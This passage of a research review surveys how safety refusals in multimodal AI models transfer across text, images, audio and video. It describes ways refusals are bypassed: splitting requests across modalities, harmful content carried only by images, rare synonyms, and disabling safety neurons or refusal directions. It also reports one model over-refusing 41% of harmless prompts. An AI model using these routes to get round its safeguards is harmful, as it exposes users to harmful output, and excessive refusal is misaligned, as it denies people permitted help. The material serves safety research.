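consistency score = e^(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the safety score across the 24 forms. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.82 means a typical spread of about 0.04, and MiniCPM-o's 0.45 a spread of about 0.16. Unified-IO 2 has the highest score of all because it is almost equally unsafe in every form. Like a comparison of accuracies, the score also can't show whether a model refused the same requests in each form.

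Some of the published safety scores don't match the rates beside them. For two modalities, Gemini 3 Pro's rates give a score of about 0.69, not the reported 0.78, so the harmful-answer rates are a better guide than the scores.

In MiniCPM-o, at least, refusals seem to fail mostly when a request is divided between modalities, rather than when it is moved out of text. The model gave harmful answers to 15.6% of requests given only as text and averaged 17.6% across the four single-modality forms. If that is a simple average, images, video and audio averaged about 18% between them. The rate was 62.3% when a typed instruction came with a picture of written words.

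### Training in one modality and testing in others

Pan and colleagues then gave copies of MiniCPM-o further safety training. They used two sets of text examples and two sets that paired images with text, and tested each copy on four forms:

| Harmful answers after training on | Text | Image and text | Speech and text | Image, speech and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 62.3% | 49.8% | 61.3% |
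| HH-Harmless (text) | 5.7% | 40.5% | 26.8% | 40.1% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 7.8% | 50.4% | 36.5% | 51.8% |
| VLGuard (images and text) | 5.6% | 13.6% | 16.9% | 25.2% |
| SPA-VL (images and text) | 5.7% | 15.6% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

They conclude that safety training helps most in the modality it used. They measure how much the training closed the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one. Training on HH-Harmless closed 48% of the gap for text, 37% for speech and about 25% for images. Training on VLGuard closed 69% for images and text, 57% for speech and text, and 48% for text alone.

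The conclusion depends partly on whether the reduction is measured in absolute or relative terms. Training on HH-Harmless lowered harmful answers by 10 percentage points in text and by more than 20 in each of the other formats, where there was more room for improvement. In relative terms, it removed 63% of the harmful answers in text but only 35% with images, which supports Pan and colleagues. Either way, the text training carried over to images and speech, but the model remained far less safe there than in text.

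Transfer in the other direction was much better. The copies trained on images and text did as well on typed requests as the best text-trained copy, and they improved greatly on spoken requests, though neither training set contained speech. The image examples also included text, so they may simply have been more varied.

The four training sets also differ in their subjects, quality and training method. To isolate the effect of modality, Pan and colleagues converted HH-Harmless and VLGuard into each of the four tested forms and trained a separate copy of the model on each version. Copies trained on the form used in the test did only slightly better than copies trained on the original set. This suggests that much of the difference in the table comes from the examples' content, and less from their modality. Matching the form helped least with requests that combined an image, speech and text.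 These results come from one fairly weak model, and a stronger one might transfer its training more fully.

### When the typed text reveals the harm

Earlier research was more optimistic about text-only training. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) reports experiments with unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain content. The researchers trained only the language backbone of vision-language models, using only text, and found that this also made the models much less harmful when requests included images. They concluded that the range of harms in the training examples mattered far more than whether the examples included images, and that adding images helped too little to be worthwhile.

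*VLSBench* (2024) raises a serious objection to such results, which is that in many tests the typed text beside an image already describes the dangerous content. A model can then refuse without using the image, so text training can seem to carry over to images when it has only improved the model's handling of text. *VLSBench* pairs images with text that doesn't reveal the harm, and on these pairs, models trained only on text did worse than models trained on images and text together.

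A simple control for this problem is to replace the image with a blank one. If the model still refuses as often, the text alone was enough to cause the refusals. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, using ten open models and 472 harmful requests that models usually refuse as text. They combined each request with eight image conditions, including no image, a blank image, a harmful picture and an image of the request in writing.

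When the typed text stated the harmful request outright, the image made little difference in most models. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the time in every condition. In Zhang and colleagues' test, Llama 3.2 and the other models refused far less often when an image was present, but that image contained part of the request. The two results are compatible if refusals depend mainly on the content of the typed text.

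Li and colleagues also typed a neutral question asking for the steps of whatever activity the image showed, so that only the image was harmful:

| Refusal rate with a neutral question | Harmful picture | Harmful words in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 10.4% | 61.7% |

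All ten models refused more often when the image contained words. Text safety training therefore seems to carry over more reliably to words in an image than to pictures of things. Some of the difference may arise because a scene can be more ambiguous than a phrase and a model may not recognise the activity. But several models refused most of the harmful pictures even with a neutral question, so refusals do not depend only on text.

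### Refusing a name but not the thing

Safety training can also fail to cover the images a model produces. Aerni and colleagues, who had found that unified models can show facts in images that they can't state in text, tested this with a harmless subject in place of unsafe content. They trained the unified model Janus-Pro to refuse requests for pictures of the subject but accept requests for other pictures. The model also had a rare term for the subject, which the refusal training didn't use.

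The trained model refused 89% of requests that named the subject in ordinary words, but only 24% of those that used the rare term. It accepted all requests for safe subjects. The model could still draw the subject when the researchers bypassed the decision to refuse, so the training had changed which requests it refused without removing the ability.

The experiment shows that the refusal depended largely on the wording of the request. It doesn't compare refusals across input modalities, because both kinds of request were typed. Aerni and colleagues attribute the result to modal aphasia, but there could be a simpler explanation. Refusal training may not extend to an unfamiliar synonym, even when the model understands it. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by repeating the test with a rare term that the model can define correctly in text.

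The researchers trained only one model, in three runs. Refusal rates varied widely between runs, but the rare term produced fewer refusals in every run. The risk they describe could still arise in practice when a developer removes unsafe pictures from the training data by searching their captions. The search will miss any picture whose caption uses an unexpected term, and the finished model may be able to draw what that picture shows.

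### Safety neurons that several modalities share

If a model uses the same parts to refuse typed, pictured and spoken requests, training those parts with text should help it refuse requests in every modality. Researchers look for such parts among the model's neurons, the individual numbers its layers compute.

In *SafeNexus*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied three omni models. For text, images and audio separately, they listed the 3% of neurons in each layer that responded most to harmful requests, leaving out any that were also in the top 3% for harmless requests. They then switched off the neurons that appeared on all three lists. Averaged across combinations of modalities, the share of harmful answers rose from 29.1% to 45.2% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 27.7% to 46.5% for VITA-1.5. Switching off the same number of random neurons raised it by at most 1.3 percentage points. Switching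 off the shared neurons hardly changed general accuracy, so they seem to matter specifically for safety.

In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Qwen3-VL-8B. They compared requests in which the danger came mainly from the image with requests in which it came mainly from the text. The two sets of safety neurons overlapped by 70% to 80% in each of ten languages. Protection again carried over less well from text to images than from images to text. Using neurons found with text risks cut harmful answers to image risks by 45%, while using neurons found with image risks cut harmful answers to text risks by 60%.

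Part of the overlap may come from the format, since both kinds of request combined an image with text. The choice of neurons also mattered less for training than the overlap suggests. Training the selected neurons lowered the rate of harmful answers to image risks from 30.7% to 6.2%, but training random neurons lowered it to 7.7%, so most of the improvement must have come from the training examples.

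*One Anchor for All* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off neurons shared across both modalities and several languages raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of harmful answers to about 50% for both image and text risks. The three papers share several authors and use closely related methods, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

Li and colleagues used a stricter test and reached a different conclusion. They kept a neuron only if replacing its value with its average for safe requests made refusals measurably less likely. They then disabled those neurons and repeated the search, in case others had been acting as backups. Each of the ten models had 48 to 130 safety neurons for text but at most nine for images, and two had none for images. Disabling the image neurons often reduced refusals of pictures like those used to find them but had no consistent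 effect on other pictures.

Disabling the text neurons lowered refusals of direct harmful requests by 43 points on average. It also lowered refusals of harmful pictures with a neutral question by 20 points on average, with drops in nine of the ten models. The text neurons therefore also help models refuse harmful pictures, which supports some sharing between text and images. Yu and colleagues' method can include neurons that have little effect individually, while Li and colleagues' method excludes them, so the two methods would give different results if refusing harmful pictures depended on many such neurons.

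Li and colleagues also looked for directions in the hidden states that separate harmful inputs from safe ones, then removed increasing numbers of them. They conclude that text safety lies in about five directions, while image safety needs at least 50. In Qwen2.5-VL, the results were:

| Drop in refusal rate, in points | 5 directions removed | 50 removed | 100 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 6 | 7 |
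| Text, random directions | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Images | 33 | 53 | 43 |
| Images, random directions | 11 | 25 | 16 |

The contrast between text and images is weaker than "five versus 50" suggests. Removing five text directions lowered refusals by only five points, so most of the model's text refusals remained. For images, removing the first five directions lowered refusals by 22 points more than removing random ones did, and removing 50 lowered them by 28 points more, so the first five again accounted for most of the effect beyond chance. The researchers could measure image refusals this way in only four of the ten models. In those four, going from five directions to 50 lowered image refusals by a further 9 to 35 points and changed text refusals by 1 to 5 points.

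Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that text safety training remains usable with images. Using only typed requests, they found the direction in a model's hidden states that separates harmless requests from harmful ones the model refuses. When they shifted the hidden states along that direction for 50 harmless requests with images, the four open models refused 68% to 92% of them. A shift of the same size in the opposite direction led to refusals at most 8% of the time, and one at right angles at most 18%.

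Zhang and colleagues also estimated how far along the direction a request must lie before a model refuses it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 91.6% of unsafe typed requests passed that point, compared with 42.6% of unsafe requests with images. They conclude that the safety mechanism is intact but many requests with images don't trigger it. This fits the hypothesis of one store with unequal access. However, the shift could be making models more likely to refuse in general, much as Cho and Park's shifts made models choose a particular letter, so its effect doesn't show that a model recognised the harm in an image and failed to act on it.

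### Repairs and their costs

If the model's safety mechanism for text still works, a repair can try to make other inputs trigger it. One method, ECSO, puts the image into words when it detects a possibly unsafe answer, so that the model's text safety training can apply. In Pan and colleagues' tests, ECSO lowered MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers to images with text from 62.3% to 33.5%, with almost no loss of general accuracy, but the extra steps slow the model down.

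Another approach adjusts the hidden states of every input while the model runs. Zhang and colleagues tested four such methods, which achieved average refusal rates of 56% to 63% on unsafe requests with images. All four lowered scores on MMBench, a test of general image understanding, by 21% to 32%. Zhang and colleagues' own method, MMAligner, changes the model through training. It moves the hidden states of unsafe requests with images just far enough for the model to refuse, and keeps those of harmless requests close to where they were.

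Using 200 matched pairs from one test set, MMAligner raised the average refusal rate on the rest of that set to 99.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same amount of data reached only 67%. MMAligner lowered scores on two tests of general ability, by about 1.1% on MMBench and 1.6% on MMStar. A model trained with another method refused nearly every unsafe request but also many harmless ones, so a high refusal rate isn't enough on its own.

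When Zhang and colleagues simulated attackers with full access to models repaired with MMAligner, up to 30% of attempts produced harmful answers, compared with at most 5% when the attackers could change only the image. The method covers only harms that someone could express in text, and the researchers didn't test it on audio.

Yu and colleagues' repair does cover audio. It trains only the neurons shared by text, images and audio, changing about 0.05% of the backbone's parameters. For requests that combined all three modalities, harmful answers fell from 40.0% to 3.6% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 69.4% to 6.4% in MiniCPM-o. General accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly in the two models for which they report it. The repair didn't make Qwen2.5-Omni more cautious, but the model was already refusing far too many harmless prompts. It refused 41.3% of a set of them before the repair and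 41.0% after.

Training only a few neurons may also protect general ability. Shi and colleagues found that a standard form of fine-tuning made LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 safer but cut its score on a test of general image skills from 47.1 to 30.0. Training only selected neurons instead made the model even safer and raised its score to 51.0. However, the standard method caused no such drop in Qwen3-VL-8B.

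Yu and colleagues trained with examples in all three modalities, so their results don't show that text training alone would have been enough. The training did carry over to video, even though none of the examples included it. On Omni-SafetyBench, Qwen2.5-Omni's rate of harmful answers to requests with video and text fell from 33.4% to 6.2%, but the training examples came from other requests in the same benchmark. On a separate video test, the rate fell less, from 30.6% to 16.6%.
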